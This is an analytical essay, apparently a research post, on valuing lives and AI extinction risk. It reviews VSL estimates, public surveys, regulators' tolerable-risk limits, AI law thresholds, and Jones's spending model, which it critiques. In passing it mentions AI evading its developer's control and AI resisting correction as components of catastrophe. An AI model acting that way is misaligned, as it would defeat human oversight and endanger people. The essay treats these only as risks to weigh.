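For accidents that kill a few dozen people, then, the public counts each death somewhere between a fifth less and a fifth more than a separate death. Part of the reason why there is no clear premium may be practical. Some of the Underground passengers doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause. People may well say the same about AI, but that would be a doubt about whether spending works, and would not mean that they consider the deaths less important. None of these surveys involved a disaster large enough to threaten a society, so they give little guidance on whether a premium appears at that scale. (Whether it ought to is a question for the theory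 of catastrophe aversion.)

### When everyone dies

There is some evidence that people don't fully account for the number of deaths when it is very large. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 20 percent. Among the half of the sample who had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5 percent. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, and many respondents apparently didn't take in that difference until they had the city as a comparison.

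Even people who do keep track of the numbers can disagree about what they are counting. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes, which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted for their survey experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*:

1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

Nearly everybody agrees that no catastrophe is the best outcome and that human extinction is worse than a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people. Measured in deaths, the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent killed is the bigger one, because it kills four times as many people as the step from 80 percent to extinction. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's future should say the step to extinction is bigger, because the survivors of an 80 percent catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe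 people who give this second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States the question, randomly divided into five groups. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| What people read | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| The same, but with zebras dying | 44% | 35% |
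| People become unable to have children and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that the future will be very long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

Most respondents think about the victims when the scenario kills people, but more of them think about the species when the victims are zebras or when there are no victims, as in the infertility scenario. The American result for infertility was not quite statistically significant.

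The first row is closest to the VSL method, which puts a price on the risk to people alive now, so the deaths of 80 percent of them come to 80 percent of the total. Most people's first reaction seems to fit this method much better than their second does. The reminder in the fourth row contains only what respondents could have worked out for themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to give that answer. These results seem to me a good reason not to treat the 23 percent as the public's settled view. The 77 percent is weaker evidence, because those respondents had to assume a utopia.

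### What the public says about AI

There appears to be no sound study of what people would pay to lower the risk of extinction from AI, and no survey that asks for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the probability of such a catastrophe, but someone who expects a 5 percent risk may still find it unacceptable.

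Americans usually tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI development for greater safety. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent preferred speed despite errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

Several polls followed in September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic employees and a call by the company's chief executive to slow down were in the news. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. On a question closer to a real trade-off, 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI for the sake of safer systems, while 37 percent would take risks to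 keep the lead. That result comes from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state outlet. Its other figures match The Blaze's, but Politico's own wording would be better.

The margin is narrow, and it can disappear when pollsters ask a different question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken later the same week. Most people wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent said that AI is developing too fast. Respondents could rate every goal as important, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government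 to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Polls by advocacy groups tend to find larger majorities. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution, asked voters in June 2024 to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. In the group's newer survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent supported a guaranteed off switch. It's surprising that the figure isn't higher, since a guaranteed off switch sounds as if it has no downside.

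None of these polls measures how much people would give up for safer AI. Someone who would wait a month for it and someone who would wait twenty years would give the same answer, so the results can't be used to derive a VSL or a risk cutoff. In the Public First poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity and 48 percent wanted a pause, so at least 15 percent of the sample saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk. Others may doubt that a pause would work, or may take "moderate" to mean one in a thousand.

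Other surveys show the same gap between fear and priority. Of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) reports this under the title *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which overstates the result because voters could name only two issues. Still, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing them, and those about jobs and children were the most effective.

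### Whether the answers fit together

The survey by Coleman and colleagues comes closest to getting answers in both money and probabilities from the same people, but it covers extinction from any cause. In July 2022, they asked 185 Americans on an online panel how likely extinction was within the next 100 years, what share of global income should go to reducing the risk, and how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the very highest priority. The median answers were 5 percent, 11 percent and 30 percent. In China, 143 people answered the two questions about likelihood, with medians of 15 percent and 40 percent.

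The answer about income fits the VSL better than might be expected. A 5 percent risk over a century is roughly 0.05 percent a year. If the spending removed all of it, people would be giving up 11 percent of a year's income to avoid a 0.05 percent risk of death, which values a life at

11 ÷ 0.05 = 220 years of income

A VSL of $10 million is about 118 years of US GDP per person, so the two figures differ by less than a factor of two.

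The agreement may well be a coincidence. Respondents weren't told how much of the risk the money would remove, and if it removed only a tenth, the value of a life would be 2,200 years of income. They also guessed that the world already spends 2 percent of its income on preventing extinction, which would be around $2 trillion a year, so they can't have had a clear idea of the sums. The scope tests suggest that many of them would have answered about 11 percent whether they believed the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent.

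The 30 percent threshold for making extinction a top priority is much harder to reconcile with a VSL. A 30 percent risk over a century is about 0.36 percent a year. At $10 million per life, removing it would be worth about $36,000 a year to each American, or roughly 40 percent of GDP per person. Valued this way, the risk would almost certainly become a government's first priority long before it reached 30 percent. But a threshold for top priority isn't the same as an acceptable risk, since someone can find a 5 percent chance of extinction intolerable and still want hospitals to come first. In another of the surveys, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order but ahead of transport. Even so, 11 percent of the world's income would be a lot to spend on an issue ranked sixth.

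If both answers came from one underlying valuation of survival, changing one should change the other. The question about the city, which came close to testing this, halved the probability that people required before extinction deserved top priority, but it hardly changed how they then divided limited resources between extinction and issues such as health care and education. In a further experiment with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues gave half of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes. The training changed neither the required probability nor the priorities, but it lowered people's median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent, which the researchers had not expected.

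A better survey would specify the change in risk. It might ask one group whether they would vote for a given tax to lower the risk of extinction from AI over the next 20 years from 2 percent to 1 percent, and ask another about lowering it to 1.5 percent. Both groups would then say how much extra risk they would accept in return for a stated rise in everyone's income. If the second group would pay about half as much as the first, and the answers about tax predicted the answers about income, the results could be used to calibrate a model. The British road surveys suggest that the first condition would be hard to meet.

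## What governments use, permit and spend

Government agencies write new rules every year, so they have to value safety whether or not the wage studies and surveys agree. The large American agencies each publish one central VSL figure. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and most of the rise since then is inflation.

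The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses nearly the same amount. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million for changes in risk that occur in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. The close match between the two departments is only weak evidence for either number, since both adjust an older estimate upward for prices and real incomes.

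EPA's figure is lower and rests on much older research. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or nearly $12 million in 2025 dollars. EPA derives the figure from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The agency concedes that these studies "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income", but its scientific advisers endorsed the figure and it has not yet chosen a replacement.

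Other rich countries use lower values than the United States. Australian regulators use about A$5.7 million in 2024 prices, a little under US$4 million, and Britain's transport department uses roughly £2 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* has separate base values for the United States, the European Union and countries at different levels of income. Anyone pricing a risk to the whole world therefore has to choose between one value for everybody and a set of values that gives more weight to American lives.

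HHS also publishes a value for a year of life, which is much higher than the $250,000 behind Jones's life-year ratio, mainly because HHS discounts future years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old can expect to live become 23.1, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000. At 7 percent, the result is $1.03 million. With $611,000 and the same consumption of $40,000, the life-year ratio would be about 15 instead of 6 (or about 11 with the $56,000 from Jones's 2025 paper), and the acceptable risk in a model built on it would be lower.

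EPA warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias, because several features of a risk affect how people see it, including whether it is voluntary, controllable and catastrophic. EPA makes no correction for these features because researchers disagree about its size and even its direction. An extinction risk from AI would differ from a workplace risk on all three features.

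### Clean air without a dollar value

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particulate matter (PM2.5, or soot), the benefits that had made the VSL so important in its work. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule on new combustion turbines, most of which burn natural gas to generate power (EPA 2026). Until EPA is confident enough in its modelling, it will report the tons of emissions and leave their health effects out of the dollar totals.

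EPA argues that its earlier analyses gave the public a false sense of precision. It especially criticizes a shortcut that multiplies each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, even though the harm depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. It also doubts that anyone can measure the health effects well where the air already meets national standards. EPA mentions the valuation of mortality only once, in a list of examples of uncertainty, so its doubts are mainly about how many deaths pollution causes.

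The decision doesn't change the VSL. On its public page on mortality risk, updated later that month, EPA still recommends the same value (stated as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars) for every analysis that puts a price on the risk of death. A rule about a carcinogen in drinking water could still use it. But the VSL has no effect on an analysis that leaves out deaths.

Leaving deaths out of the total hardly matters in the turbine analysis. The rule saves operators $34 million to $87 million over eight years, and the yearly change in nitrogen oxides, which help to form soot and ozone, ranges from 88 tons more to 296 tons fewer. For a major rule, the omission could matter a great deal. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite EPA's claim that its 2024 soot standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring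 up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. That is about $10 million for each death, so leaving the deaths out would remove most of the benefit from the total.

Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, object that costs are uncertain too, and count only six lines about that uncertainty in the turbine analysis. EPA still reports costs in dollars. Their objection seems the best argument against the decision, because uncertainty about both costs and benefits is a reason to give ranges for both. Removing only the benefits makes every rule look worse. An EPA spokesperson told Gizmodo that the agency still considers the health effects but will not monetize them "at this time".

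An agency that left out every benefit it couldn't model with confidence would count the costs of an AI safety rule to developers in full and the reduction in extinction risk at zero. Epidemiologists have studied soot and mortality for decades, but no comparable data exist on AI and extinction. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes estimating uncertain risks instead of leaving them out. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

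### Airbags and the price of a bargain

An official VSL is the value an agency plans to use, but its decisions may imply a different one. Airbags cost about $1.2 million per death averted, roughly a tenth of the official values. This does not show that the American government values a life at $1.2 million.

Platypus Economics calculates that, at a VSL of $10 million, the lives airbags save are worth about $50 billion a year. Saving them cost only $6 billion because the technology happened to be cheap. If airbags had cost three times as much, regulators might well have required them anyway. The $1.2 million per life saved is therefore a lower bound on the cost regulators would accept. Carlson's estimates from the B-58 ejection capsule were minimums for the same reason.

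An upper bound has to come from something that regulators rejected. Suppose they considered and rejected another device that would save 100 lives a year for $2 billion, or $20 million per life. Together, the two decisions would put their valuation of a life between $1.2 million and $20 million, assuming they knew the figures and rejected the device because of its cost.

The same caution applies to spending on AI safety, because a small budget might mean that governments care little about the risk or that they know of few projects that would reduce it.

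### What the United States gave up during Covid-19

Jones uses the pandemic as a second benchmark for how much a country might spend on AI safety. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The 1 percent risk he considers for AI is a little over three times as large, so a proportional response would cost about 13 percent of a year's GDP.

The episode supports a large budget, but it doesn't support a VSL of $10 million. US GDP per person was about $64,000 in 2020, and 4 percent of that is roughly $2,600. If the money had bought the removal of a 0.3 percent risk, the implied value of a life would be

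$2,600 ÷ 0.003 ≈ $870,000

At $10 million per life, removing the risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or nearly half of a year's GDP. A model of what people would have paid to avoid all the deaths also gives far more than 4 percent.

However, nobody chose the 4 percent loss of GDP. Many people stopped flying and eating out before any government told them to, while factories ran short of parts and lost foreign customers. Some of the lost output did nothing to protect people. GDP also leaves out much of what people gave up, such as a year of normal schooling or visits to dying relatives.

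The 0.3 percent is just as doubtful, because the calculation needs the amount by which people's sacrifices lowered the risk. The precautions didn't eliminate the risk, since more than a million Americans, about 0.3 percent of the population, died of Covid-19. If the precautions prevented a further 0.3 percent from dying, the estimate remains $870,000, but if they prevented 0.1 percent, it rises to $2.6 million. No one observed the pandemic without the precautions, so any estimate of the deaths they prevented depends on a model of the disease.

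In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's 2025 paper, Chevalier (2025) says that people who stayed at home during the Covid-19 pandemic mostly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that lowers the risk of extinction from AI, however, protects other countries' citizens as much as its own.

### What NASA's asteroid budget implies

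Chevalier therefore turns to asteroids, a danger that more closely resembles extinction from AI. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier asks what value of life would justify the amount the United States has spent on this kind of defence.

She starts with two probabilities. An asteroid large enough to threaten civilization arrives about once in 700,000 years. A smaller "city-killer" arrives about once in 20,000 years and has a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States, which covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface. The yearly risk is then

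1/700,000 + (1/20,000 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4 in a million

or 24 in a million over ten years. She guesses that NASA's work has halved it, which is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million Americans, that comes to about 4,100 expected deaths averted. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion, so

$3 billion ÷ 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones's benchmark for the same exercise is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

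Chevalier's weakest step is her treatment of city-killers, asteroids able to destroy one city. She multiplies the whole risk by 340 million, which assumes that a city-killer would kill every American. City-killers account for about 40 percent of the risk in her sum. If each killed a million people instead, which is still a high estimate because most of the country isn't city, they would add almost nothing to the expected deaths.

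Her guess that the risk has halved matters even more. An asteroid that could end civilization is about a kilometre across. DART moved one about 160 metres across, which would have less than a hundredth of the mass. Astronomers had also found most of the kilometre-sized asteroids near Earth before 2015, when the spending she counts began. The $3 billion quite possibly lowered the risk from large asteroids by much less than half. The table shows how the answer changes.

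| Assumptions | Implied value of an American life |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's own | $0.75 million |
| A city-killer kills one million people | $1.2 million |
| As above, and a large asteroid kills half of all Americans | $2.5 million |
| A city-killer kills one million, a large asteroid kills everyone, and spending cut the large-asteroid risk by 5 percent | $12 million |

The last row is close to the official VSLs. The tenfold gap could therefore come entirely from a guess about how well the programme works, although this doesn't make 5 percent the right number.

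The $3 billion also protected people outside the United States, and if their lives count equally, the implied value falls to about $50,000 per life. Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits, although she assumes the reduction in risk is permanent. Counting more years makes no difference if NASA has to keep spending its current $300 million a year to maintain the protection, but it lowers the implied value if maintenance costs less.

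A low cost per life saved shows that NASA placed a low value on life only if it could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that each further dollar would lower the risk by as much as the last. She acknowledges that further spending may reduce risk by less, which would raise the implied value.

Chevalier's case that the United States underspends on asteroid defence is stronger without the division. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but it left the project largely unfunded for years, and NASA missed the deadline. Public opposition doesn't seem to explain the lack of funding. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. Since most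 people support the programme and few could say what it costs, the size of its budget is poor evidence of how much they value survival.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators in several industries also use numerical limits on how likely a death or a disaster may be. A strict limit rules out any risk above a certain level whatever the benefit, whereas with a VSL a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

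Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out the best-known limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional cases. For members of the public, on whom someone else imposes the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The VSL is used to value that benefit, which is then multiplied, and British regulators have suggested factors of up to 10 where the risk to the public is high. At £2 million per life, a company could have to spend up to £20 million to prevent one expected death.

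| Regulator | What the limit or goal covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | One member of the public's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | An accident at one site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| UK nuclear regulator | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US nuclear regulator | Prompt death of a person living near a reactor | about 1 in 2 million a year |
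| US and European aviation regulators | Any one failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

Nuclear and aviation regulators based their safety targets on risks that people already lived with, not on a common value of life. The American nuclear goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that its neighbours already face. Aviation regulators started from the record of earlier airliners, about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems, then divided that share among an assumed 100 possible failures, which gives each a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

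Some limits become stricter as the number of deaths rises. American guidance for small aeroplanes has allowed a catastrophic failure once in a million flight hours in the lightest single-engine models, but only once in a billion in commuter planes. Dutch planners long used a guide value for hazardous sites that was stricter still about large accidents:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
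|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The last column falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next (taking the smallest number of deaths in each), whereas it would stay the same if regulators cared only about expected deaths. The Dutch rule therefore weights a death in a 1,000-death accident 100 times as heavily as one in a 10-death accident. A VSL weights them equally, as the London Underground passengers roughly did. The Dutch rule may reflect blame and political disruption as well as the deaths themselves.

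Jones's 1 percent risk of extinction, spread over 10 to 20 years, gives each person a yearly risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. That is five to ten times HSE's limit for the public and close to its limit for workers. The comparison requires no assumption about how to weigh large disasters, because HSE's limit concerns one person's chance of dying. But it applies a limit for a single industrial site to a whole technology, and HSE never intended the limit to decide whether a country should adopt a technology.

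Extending the limits on large accidents is much less useful. If the limit for 50 deaths tightened in proportion to the death toll, an event that killed all 8 billion people would have to be rarer than about once in 800 billion years. Nobody could show that AI, or anything else, met such a standard.

### Casualty thresholds in AI rules

The new laws on advanced AI list numbers of deaths and dollars side by side, so readers may be tempted to divide one by the other. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

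New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Amendments in 2026 brought it into line with California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Dollars per casualty |
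|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |

The first three ratios are close to an official VSL, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. The New York figure doubled when legislators copied California's threshold, surely not because they had decided a life was worth twice as much. OpenAI's ratio could be anywhere from about $20 million to several hundred million dollars, depending on how many thousands of people and how many hundreds of billions of dollars the company has in mind.

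The ratio also treats a serious injury as equal to a death, which no VSL does. More importantly, the two halves of each threshold are alternatives, so either 51 casualties or slightly more than $1 billion in damage is enough to bring an incident within the law. To write such a rule, legislators only have to decide that both are bad enough to deserve attention, not that they are equally bad or that preventing the casualties is worth $1 billion.

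A trigger also determines which duties apply, and those duties cost far less than the harm. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Dividing that maximum by 51 casualties gives less than $20,000 per casualty, but this is as meaningless a value as the $20 million.

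These texts contain no probabilities, which is the more serious gap for deciding how much risk to accept. HSE's rule sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. California and New York use almost the same number of casualties, but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Each developer describes in its own framework the thresholds it will use to judge whether a model is too dangerous, so developers largely choose what probability is acceptable.

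## Models of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

A government can ask how much it should spend to make a catastrophe less likely, even where no law sets a maximum probability for one. Jones built a small model of that decision in March 2025, before he went on leave to Anthropic. In the model, advanced AI arrives whatever anyone does. People spend part of their income on making AI safer and consume the rest. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or turns out to be permanently safe. People care only about their own lives, so the model gives no weight to future generations.

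They should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. In symbols,

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β · *V*

Here *c* is consumption, *x* is safety spending, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as *x* rises. *V* is the utility of the life people have left if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, times the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x*/δ and rearranging gives

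safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × remaining-life ratio

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess. With a 1 percent risk and the remaining-life ratio of 180,

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so safety spending should be about 1.8 percent of consumption.

Average consumption is $56,000, so spending 1.8 percent of it comes to about $1,000. Raising that spending by 1 percent costs $10 and lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of 1 percent, or one in a million. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $10, the same as it costs, so people gain nothing by spending more.

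### What the full model recommends

Effectiveness is unlikely to stay at 0.01 however much a country spends, so the full model uses a curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−α*x*)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending. Spending can remove at most a share φ (phi) of that risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction ξ (xi) of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem.

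In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. He sets gamma to 2 and the VSL to $10 million. The table gives the best level of spending in the baseline case and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
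| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

Halving the risk and halving the VSL have the same effect on spending because only their product matters. A country may spend less when its spending is more effective, because it removes most of the removable risk sooner.

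Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, zero in 33 percent, and between those levels in only about 2 percent.

Zero is best when even the first dollar of safety costs more than it's worth. Jones's approximate condition for this is

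ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

where *T* is the number of years of spending and WTP is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of consumption. At the baseline WTP is about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above 1. It falls below 1 if a year's GDP eliminates a fifth as much risk, if a fifth as much of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1 percent.

These figures come from the working paper, and Jones repeated the main ones in slides he presented in August 2025. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still claims that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and that 5 percent could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

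### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline recommendation costs more than it is worth by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of income, or $88,000 per person if income equals the average American's consumption of $56,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

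The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model expresses safety spending as a share of ten years' income, but the value of life relative to one year's consumption. It therefore counts ten years of spending towards making AI safer, but only one year of the cost to people. The ratio of 180 applies to a single year's spending, so the 1.8 percent in the simple example is right as a one-off payment. If the payments last ten years, the ratio should be 18.

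With the units matched, *T* drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the left side at the baseline is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. People would then be giving up a year of consumption to gain something worth about a third of a year, so the best level of spending is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so zero would also be best in well over half of the runs.

Even with the correction, large budgets can still be reasonable if the risk is high enough. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's results for a ten-year period still hold for risks ten times as high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would be right for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk.

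Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". Whether it justifies a large budget depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and at the baseline the reduction would be too small.

### Where the risk figures come from

The corrected model recommends nothing for a risk of 1 percent and a sixth of GDP for a risk of 10 percent. Experts disagree by much more than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect other estimates, including these:

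| Who | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | over 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, in March 2026 | about 3% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% |

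All the estimates except the Metaculus figure come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. The Metaculus figure covers the period up to 2100, and many individuals give no date at all, whereas Jones's model needs the probability for roughly the next ten years.

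The choice of period makes a big difference. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent per decade, the same as Jones's benchmark. Shulman and Thornley also spread Ord's estimates evenly in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, but they acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away. The model also requires an estimate of the risk if nobody spent anything on safety. Most experts presumably allow for the precautions they expect, so their figures may be too low for this purpose.

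Surveys and forecasts also have problems. Shulman and Thornley cite a finding that slight changes in wording implausibly changed AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey. Metaculus forecasters have little to lose by predicting survival, because their points are worthless if everyone dies.

Growiec and Prettner show how little knowledge a respectable-looking estimate may require. They break the risk into four questions. Will AI that can do all valuable work arrive? Will it take over important decisions? Will its goals be wrong from the start? If not, will it resist correction when they go wrong later? Someone with no idea might answer 50 percent to each, which gives

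0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%

That is almost exactly Bengio's figure, though he may not have reached it that way. Splitting the problem into more or fewer steps would have given a different answer, even with no change in what we know.

These estimates cannot show whether the risk over the next decade is 1 percent or 10 percent, so a case for spending is much stronger if it holds at 1 percent.

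### How much safety a dollar buys

The least certain input is ξ, the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has observed how much spending on AI safety reduces extinction risk, so Jones's value for ξ is a guess. In his simulations, he lets it vary from 0, where spending is useless, to 0.99, where it is almost completely effective.

On his baseline curve, the first billion dollars reduces the risk hardly more than the hundredth billion does. In most fields people do the cheapest and most useful things first, so the first billion should be much more effective. With a curve that allowed for this, the optimal budget would more often be small and less often be zero.

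In his August slides, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. On his baseline curve, $100 billion would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9988 percent. If the life of each of 340 million Americans is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $41 billion. The spending is therefore justified only if the first $100 billion reduces risk at least two and a half times as much as the curve implies, which is quite possible.

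In October 2025, RAND published a report that starts from the cost. Its authors consider what must be true for the benefits of preventing AI risks, limiting them or responding to them to justify the expense. For extinction risk the simplest version of this test is to divide the cost per person by the VSL. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each:

| Total spending | Cost per American | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
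|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $10 billion | $29 | 1 in 340,000 |
| $100 billion | $294 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $8,500 | about 1 in 1,200 |

If the risk is 1 percent, spending a billion dollars pays for itself if it removes at least 1/34,000 of that risk. The required reduction is so small that it makes a much better case for modest spending than the 15.8 percent figure does. Still, any particular project might not achieve it, and some safety research could even increase the risk, for example by making a dangerous system reliable enough to sell.

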